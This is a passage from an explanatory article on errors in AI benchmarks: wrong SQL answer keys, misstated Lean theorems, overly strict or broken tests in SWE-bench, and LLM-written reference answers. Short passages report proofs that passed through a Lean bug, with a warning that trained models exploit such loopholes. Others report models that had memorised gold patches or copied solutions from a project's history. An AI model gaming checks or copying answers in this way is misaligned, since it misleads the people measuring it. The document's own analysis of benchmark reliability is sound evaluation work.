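Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the condition holds whenever the day is greater than 30, whatever the month. The program therefore rejects the 31st of every month, including valid dates such as 31 December. No original test used such a date, so the mistake went unnoticed. If EvalPlus had taken its expected outputs from this program, it would have marked correct date checkers as wrong. Comparing two versions would still miss an error that both share, such as a misreading of the task description.

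### Execution accuracy: comparing two tables

Many organisations keep their records in databases and retrieve them with queries in a language called SQL. In a text-to-SQL benchmark, the model gets a question in English and a description of a database, sometimes with notes on specialist terms, and writes a query that should answer the question. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of items on which the model's query $\hat{Q}_i$ and the stored query $Q_i$ return the same table from the database $D_i$:

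$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{Q}_i(D_i) = Q_i(D_i)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two tables match and 0 otherwise. As with HumanEval, the model's code does not have to look like the stored code. But two queries can return the same table from one database and different tables from another, and the stored query may be wrong.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, describe an item with both problems. It comes from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and the question is which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The stored query is essentially this:

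```sql
SELECT driverId
FROM lapTimes JOIN races ON lapTimes.raceId = races.raceId
WHERE races.name = 'French Grand Prix' AND lap = 3
ORDER BY time DESC
LIMIT 1
```

The query sorts the lap times from largest to smallest and keeps the driver at the top. But the database stores lap times as text, and a computer sorts text one character at a time. A lap of 1:52.000 ranks above one of 11:00.365, as if the eleven-minute lap were faster, because both start with 1 and a colon comes after the digit 1 in character order. BIRD's data contained no lap that exposed this mistake, so the query returned the right driver by luck, and a model that wrote the same query got credit. When the researchers added an invented driver with a lap of 11:00.365, the query failed.

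An error in the stored query can also cause a correct one to be marked wrong. Suppose a clinic's database has one row for each blood test, and the question is how many patients had a high result. Two patients did, Ana three times and Ben once. If the annotator forgot DISTINCT, the stored query counts rows and returns 4, so a model's query that correctly counts distinct patients and returns 2 gets no credit.

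BIRD's annotators wrongly left DISTINCT out of their stored queries for at least five of 100 items that Jin and colleagues re-examined. CHESS, a system that uses language models to build queries in several stages, included DISTINCT and lost credit on all five. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, also left it out on two of the five and got credit. Each of these two stored queries caused a false rejection and a false acceptance.

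### Annotation errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow

Jin and colleagues built a checking agent on OpenAI's o3 model to find out how common such errors are. The agent ran small queries against the database to test each part of an annotation, then wrote a report. Human SQL experts checked every reported problem and looked for similar ones elsewhere in the same databases.

They found errors in 263 of the 498 distinct items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%). An earlier audit by Arcwise had found 161. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with longer queries, they found errors in 76 of the 121 items whose stored queries were public (62.8%).

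| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | 77 | 37 | A search for weather near a given point swaps latitude and longitude |
| The query misuses the data | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget entries, and the query does not add them up |
| The annotator lacked specialist knowledge | 28 | 9 | The query leaves out Formula 1 drivers who finished a lap behind the leader |
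| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a diagnosis column, and the question does not specify which to use |

For seven of the ambiguous Spider items, an answer with the right information gets no credit unless it removes quotation marks from the output, although the questions do not mention this.

These errors remained despite careful procedures. Two annotators worked independently on each BIRD item before an expert reviewed it. Spider's developers had corrected 45% of their items in one round of checks and 5% in the next. The audit used the August 2025 version of Spider's stored queries, which the developers updated that October, so the 62.8% figure may no longer apply.

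The rates also include items with an ambiguous question but a reasonable stored query. A second part of the study better indicates how often the query itself was wrong. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 items randomly sampled from BIRD's development set, and changed the stored query in 41.

They then tested 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions of this sample. Twelve scored higher after the corrections. CHESS gained the most, from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. Systems moved five places in the ranking on average. The table shows six of the systems.

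| System | Original rank | Rank after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Independent errors in the answer key would have narrowed the gaps between systems but reordered them less. Some systems must therefore have reproduced the annotators' habits more than others, as SFT CodeS-15B did with DISTINCT.

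Fairer grading does not explain all of the change. With 100 items, each is worth a full point, so close competitors can swap places by chance. Jin and colleagues also rewrote some of the questions, which made the task clearer. When human annotators corrected only the stored queries, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the fully corrected one, so the clearer questions must have contributed. Adding rows to the databases made little difference, as the rankings with and without them correlated at 0.95. Lucky passes like the lap-time query therefore affected this leaderboard much less than wrong stored queries and unclear questions did.

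### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof leaves less to chance than a set of tests, because it covers every case at once. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its core, called the kernel, is a program that checks whether a proof establishes its statement. Here is a very short example:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
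  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. Let $p$ be "it is raining" and $q$ be "it is cold". The theorem is that if it is raining and cold, then it is cold and raining. The name $h$ stands for a proof of the assumption, "$p$ and $q$". The second line is the proof, which combines the right half of $h$, which proves $q$, with the left half, which proves $p$, in that order. The kernel works out what each part proves and compares the result with the statement. If the halves were in the other order, Lean would reject the proof, because the first part would prove $p$ where the statement requires $q$.

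Research proofs are far longer, but the kernel checks them the same way. Every step must follow from Lean's rules of logic, a few basic axioms, or theorems that the kernel has already checked. Mathematicians and models usually write proofs with commands called tactics, which search for the steps automatically. A tactic may contain bugs, but the steps it produces must still pass the kernel's check.

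An evaluator therefore needs no answer key, unlike in the original FrontierMath, where a stored answer could be wrong. Any valid proof gets credit, even a new one, so evaluators can use unsolved problems.

The software around the kernel can still fail. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let a tactic named "apply?" report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found that at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. They warn that models trained by trial and error will find any loophole that earns a reward.

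### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The model may prove the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

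Some problems had to be restated to fit this format. One is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A checking program called Comparator then applies three conditions to the submission:

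1. It must prove exactly the statement that the evaluator supplied, with all definitions unchanged.
2. It may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
3. The kernel must accept the whole proof again from scratch, in a clean copy of Lean that the model could not alter.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. One solution concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of $n$ whole numbers. In 1934 Erdős and Turán proved that there are at least about $\log n$ such primes, and Erdős later conjectured that the number grows faster than $\log n$. GPT-6 Astra proved this conjecture, at a cost of \$247, by showing that the number is at least a constant times $\sqrt{n}$.

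GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run but got no credit because the attempt cost $405. The score therefore reflects the price limit as well as what Lean certified. The conjecture dates from 1931 and concerns sets in which no two groups of numbers have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra showed that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

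GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five solved conjectures in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it is not a benchmark score. The more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month included solutions to many of the 17.

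The main weakness of the format is false rejection. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, from outside the benchmark, of how long a Lean proof can be. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The 18-page version could cite a deep earlier result, but the Lean version had to prove it from first principles.

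### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, once contained a statement that did not match the original problem. The original concerns an endless string of letters that repeats after $N$ places but not after fewer. The Lean version required that no number below $N$ be a repeat length. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a string by 0 places never changes it, so 0 counts as a repeat length for every string and no string could satisfy the condition.

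Anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so a model could prove the theorem in a few lines by showing the contradiction, without doing any of the intended mathematics. Lean would correctly accept this proof. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

A misstatement can also make a true theorem impossible to prove. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that this rule changes the meaning of an item in another benchmark, FormalMath. The item compares the set of numbers of the form $a^2 + 1$ (2, 5, 10, 17 and so on) with the set of numbers of the form $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers.

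| $b$ | $b^2 - 4b + 5$ in ordinary arithmetic | The same formula in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In ordinary arithmetic, the second set contains all of the first and also the number 1, as the item asks the model to prove. In Lean, the second set starts at 5, so it lacks the number 2 and the claim is false.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and the software could prove that 398 of these involved an error, such as an impossible assumption or a false theorem. Half of the 398 came from ProverBench, which declared statements as axioms that a model could cite without proof. Many of the versions overlap, so these figures do not give an error rate. The checks also cannot detect a statement that is sensible but differs from the original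 problem.

### Easier theorems and impossible ones

Some of these errors lower scores by making a statement impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved three of them and Kimina-Prover-8B proved two. Other errors raise scores by making the statement easier than the original problem. For example, one olympiad problem in the benchmark miniF2F is to find the value of a function at one point, but the Lean version required only a rule that gives each value from the one before it.

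*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) measured both effects. It corrected more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements in miniF2F. Sixteen of the original statements were unprovable, and many more were too easy. The table shows results on the 244 test problems, and its last two columns cover the 45 problems that the original statements had simplified most.

| Model | All problems, original | All problems, corrected | Solved out of 13 formerly unprovable | Solved out of 45, original | Solved out of 45, corrected |
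|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 8 | 42 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 5 | 37 | 27 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 5 | 33 | 24 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 4 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 4 | 21 | 10 |

Every model solved more of the repaired problems but lost more on the others than it gained, so the old benchmark had overstated the models' ability, though their ranking did not change. The simplified problems had also hidden differences between models. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina each solved 33 of the 45 simplified problems, but Kimina solved 11 more than Goedel-Prover-SFT once the problems were restored to their intended difficulty.

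Open problems are harder to state correctly, because there is no known proof to test the wording against. FrontierMath Erdős takes the statements for 50 of its 68 conjectures from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Conjectures* that contributors have fixed 291 misstatements in the library.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved a formal statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". The proof was valid, but the statement was weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind. Erdős had described the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them, and without that condition it follows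 from a known result.

An AI system wrote the other 18 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom reviewed them, though Epoch AI acknowledged at the launch that they might still contain errors. A model can prove either a conjecture or its negation, so a misstatement that makes a conjecture trivially true or plainly false would usually make it easy to solve and inflate the score. Such errors are fairly likely to be found, because mathematicians will look closely at a short solution to a famous problem. Firsching and colleagues regularly run automatic provers on their library, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveal misstatements. A misstatement that leaves a conjecture about as hard as before will probably go unnoticed until someone solves the conjecture.

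## SWE-bench: tests taken from real software projects

SWE-bench takes its tasks and tests from real software projects, unlike HumanEval, whose tests check short functions that its developers made up. In those projects, a programmer wrote each test to check one particular change, so the tests often reject correct changes written by other people. OpenAI has adopted and then abandoned two attempts to fix this.

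### From a bug report to a benchmark task

Many software projects keep their code on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue there. A programmer can then propose a fix in a pull request, which often contains both the changed code and new tests for it. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it into the project if they approve.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

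| Part of the task | Where it comes from | Visible to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem description | The text of the issue | Yes |
| Code | The project as it was before the fix | Yes |
| Gold patch | The merged changes to the program | No |
| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests that fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch | No |
| Pass-to-pass tests | Tests that pass both before and after the gold patch | No |

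The fail-to-pass tests are meant to check whether a patch resolves the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests are meant to check whether it breaks anything that used to work. A model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both sets. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average gold patch adds or removes about 33 lines. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

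### Why one developer's tests are a poor standard

The grader never compares the model's patch with the gold patch, so in principle any working fix can pass. But the developer who wrote the tests knew how the gold patch worked, so the tests may call a function that the patch introduced or check for wording settled during review. This is harmless within the project, where the tests only need to catch later changes that break the code. However, a different fix for the same issue would fail those tests if it used other names or wording.

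OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that one function ignored its "copy" setting. The obvious fix is to make the setting work, but the project's developers decided to retire it and show a warning whenever someone used it. The hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the developers settled the wording in a discussion that the model cannot see.

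A developer's tests can also be too lenient, as some of HumanEval's were.

### SWE-bench Verified: 500 tasks that people had checked

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. The developers flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the hardest as possible, and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

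GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The review kept 31.7% of the sampled tasks, so solving 33.2% of those would account for about 10.5 points of the original score. The other 5.5 points would have come from the removed tasks, which means GPT-4o solved roughly 8% of them. The review therefore removed some solvable tasks along with the impossible ones, as expected when any one of three reviewers could reject a task.

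Epoch AI was later confident that only 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were flawed. It pointed out that three people had checked each task and that the projects' maintainers had approved every fix. But maintainers approve a fix without considering whether its tests would be fair to a different fix.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages, and the table also shows them as numbers of tasks.

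| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests for additional features that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of software. Python programmers can add a type hint to a variable, such as a note that it holds text, and the issue asks for these hints to appear in the diagrams. The gold patch includes a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file starts by importing it:

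```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If no function has that name, Python stops at this line and runs none of the tests in the file. Suppose three models each write a patch that makes the hints appear correctly:

| Patch | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds a function called `get_annotation` | The tests run, and the patch can pass |
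| Adds the same function but calls it `read_type_hint` | Import error, no credit |
| Changes the existing functions without adding one | Import error, no credit |

The audit's example of an incomplete description comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers $x$ such that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the issue, the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $p$ divides $a$, as it does when $a = 289$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$, since 289 is 17 × 17. A model can fix this by adding a check for that case. But the original pull request resolved three issues and also extended the function to values of $p$ that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the description includes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests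 for the other two.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct patches are a common reason for failure. O3 regularly passed the other 362 tasks, so few of them can have tests that are impossible to satisfy. Some may instead have tests that accept incomplete fixes, a flaw that would be most common among tasks that models pass. The audit did not cover these 362 tasks, so 16.4% is a minimum. It is well above the earlier estimate from Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

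Some models pass the 82 flawed tasks, partly because of contamination. If none could, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

### Models that had seen the gold patch

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points of its score on Verified. One of these tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

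OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, with up to 15 turns for each task. Each of the three models reproduced details of at least one gold patch. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recited the task description and the patch. These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores.

Overly strict tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that has memorized the gold patch can reproduce the function name the tests require, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the patch has to guess it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

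### SWE-Bench Pro: longer tasks and longer descriptions

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems with *SWE-Bench Pro*, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and gold patches that average 107 lines across four files. To limit contamination, they chose public projects whose licences make commercial reuse legally awkward, and bought private code from startups. They released 731 of the tasks and kept the rest private.

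To prevent false rejections, people added a list of requirements to each description, based on what the tests check. If a test requires an exact error message, the requirements include that message. If the tests call a new function, the description includes its name. For example, one task is to make Google Books a source of data for Open Library, an online book catalogue, and its requirements include writing a function called `stage_from_google_books`. A similar requirement would have prevented the import error in the pylint task.

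When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false rejections, but some of it probably reflects a harder task, because the requirements also tell the model what to build. A programmer who starts from an ordinary issue has to work that out, so a benchmark that provides every detail doesn't test that part of the job.

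In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project's code. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
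- Five experienced software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows them fails.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The agents may have cleared some tasks correctly, since they could check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. They may also have missed lenient tests that the engineers noticed. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming their own view of each task. Both reviews covered only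 the 286 flagged tasks, so any flaws in the other 445 are uncounted.

### What a score of 80.3% implies

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (587 tasks passed) in eight months. If flaws made 30% of the tasks impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%. The table shows what the higher score implies under each review.

| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
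| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main flaw is low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Possible accuracy on the sound tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

By the engineers' count, even if the model solved every sound task, it also passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests can explain up to 69 of these passes. On at least 36 others, the model must have met a requirement that was hidden, needlessly specific or at odds with the description. It may have guessed correctly or had access to the answer. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro in February, though less than in Verified. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from a project's stored history of changes.

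The last row of the table matters most for comparing models, because two models that both score 80.3% could differ by as much as 30 points on the sound tasks, depending on which broken tasks they passed. That is an extreme case, but much smaller differences could reorder the leading models. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in the index, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Some of that change may come from the difference in tasks rather than from broken tests or copying.

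### An agent that audits benchmarks

OpenAI's reviews took a lot of skilled labour for a single benchmark. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, automated most of this work with a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit:

1. An agent downloads a benchmark and puts the files for each task into a standard form.
2. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the instructions, the tests and any stored answer. It imagines giving the instructions alone to five experienced developers and asks whether most of them could produce a solution that the tests accept.
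3. The agent rates each problem it finds as minor or major. A minor problem is one that a competent developer could overcome with some work, and a major one leaves the developer with almost no way to know what the tests require.
4. For each problem, it cites the files that support its finding and suggests a correction.

In static mode, the agent reads only the benchmark's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of models attempting the task, which can expose faults that appear only when the software runs.

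The researchers ran the static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. It flagged major problems in 14.1% of tasks in coding benchmarks, compared with 41.5% in medical benchmarks and 42.2% in safety benchmarks.

People then checked samples of the findings to estimate precision, the share of reported problems that are real.

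| Sample | Findings checked | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major problems, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor problems, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major problems, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The static samples came from 12 well-known benchmarks, so the tool's precision on the other 156 is unknown. Some of those results look suspicious. On one safety benchmark, the agent reported a major problem in 115 of 116 tasks, which could mean the benchmark is very poor or the agent misunderstood how it works.

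The tool can miss many flaws despite its high precision. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently corrected 21 problems, of which the tool fully identified 14 and partly identified three more. On SWE-bench Verified, the static mode reported major problems in only 21 of the 500 tasks, including the pylint and SymPy examples, whereas OpenAI's engineers had found 82 flawed tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the tool reported major problems in 11.6% of the public tasks, and major or minor problems in 31.1%. The second figure is close to OpenAI's estimate, which suggests that the share of tasks judged flawed depends partly on how much guesswork an auditor considers fair.

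Wang and colleagues report that removing the flawed tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models. An auditor that reads failed attempts might mislabel hard tasks as flawed, and removing those tasks would raise scores only because they were hard. The researchers tested for this and concluded that the models' failures did not cause the extra findings in trajectory mode.

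### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Even a fair set of tests covers only part of what a software project needs. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked maintainers to review patches that AI agents had written for Verified tasks. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would, so METR does not treat this result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

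Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made the maintainer's decision the reference in its FrontierCode benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The developers wrote down what a patch must do before they would merge it, and the benchmark checks these criteria in several ways:

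| Criterion | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch works | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names used in the patch |
| The model's own tests are useful | They must fail on the old code |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | A program checks which files changed and by how much |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | An LLM judge compares the patch with a written criterion |

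Adapting the tests would solve the pylint problem without telling the model which name to use. But a language model that edits a test could make it accept a wrong patch.

Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted share of all the criteria. One task in a C++ project is to send every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, that change will split the message in two. The maintainer made this a blocker, though another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a small correction later.

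Each author tested the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad patch and then writing a valid patch that differed from the reference solution. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, although in the announcement this figure sometimes refers only to false acceptances.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses the same method with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found subtle errors in the original changes, including a security vulnerability that they reported to the project. Maintainers had accepted those changes, so merging is an imperfect standard too.

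At the launch, the eight models compared scored between 17.7% (Kimi K3) and 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5). On the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, the same models scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. The stricter criteria separate the models much more clearly, but a wider spread doesn't show that the order is right.

Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, the description may report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a patch must fix both. This resembles the SymPy task, where hidden tests covered problems the description left out. Cognition argues that a model can be expected to infer these conditions from the instructions and the existing code. That is plausible for a second copy of the same bug, but much less so for SymPy's other two issues, which were separate from the one described. Someone still has to decide what a careful programmer would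 notice, and experienced engineers and AI agents disagreed about dozens of such cases in SWE-Bench Pro. Lu and colleagues had no plans to publish FrontierCode's tasks, because publication could lead to contamination. Outsiders therefore cannot check what its maintainers expected a model to infer.

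## Answer keys and labels written by language models

FrontierCode's developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. In that time, a language model can write thousands of questions with reference answers at a tiny fraction of the cost. But a benchmark becomes circular when its reference answers come from the same kind of system it tests, because any error the two systems share counts as correct.

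### ERI: one model writes the questions and the answers

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 57,750 engineering questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers. The questions cover 55 subdomains, from statics to wildland fire behaviour, and include calculations, design problems and troubleshooting. An engineer who took 20 minutes to write and answer each question would need more than 19,000 hours to produce the full set.

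A program removed duplicates and malformed entries, and GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, rated the quality of a random tenth. Naser and colleagues left checks by human experts to future work.

They then tested seven models on about a tenth of the questions. Three LLM judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maker | Average score |
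|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 4.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 4.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 4.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 3.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 2.96 |

GPT-5 leads by 0.17 points, and it comes from the same company as GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the references. GPT-5 may be the best of the seven models at engineering, or it may share more of GPT-5 Mini's mistakes than the others do.

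### How shared errors reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, each with one correct answer, a language model writes the answer key and gets 90 answers right. Two other models then take the test.

| | 90 questions with a correct key | 10 questions with a wrong key | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86 right | 2 right, 8 repeat the key's error | 88% | 94% |
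| Model B | 83 right | 9 right, 1 wrong in a different way | 92% | 83% |

B is the better model by 4 points, but A wins by 11. To see why, let $u$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without credit, because the key is wrong, and $s$ the share on which it repeats the key's error. If $a$ is true accuracy, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a - u + s$$

For A, this gives 88 − 2 + 8 = 94. For B, it gives 92 − 9 + 0 = 83.

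B's score is about what the earlier formula predicts when a model's errors are independent of the key's, since 0.92 × 0.90 is roughly 0.83. A's score is impossible under that assumption. A model that answered all 100 questions correctly would score 90% and rank below A. The evaluator would have no reason to suspect a problem, because 94% is a believable score and nobody has measured the key's error rate.

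A could repeat far fewer than eight of the key's ten errors and still outscore B. Suppose its true accuracy stayed at 88%, with 81 right answers on the questions with a correct key and 7 on the ten with a wrong key, and it repeated the key's error on the other three. It would score 81 + 3 = 84, one point ahead of B.

### Whether reference errors affect every model equally

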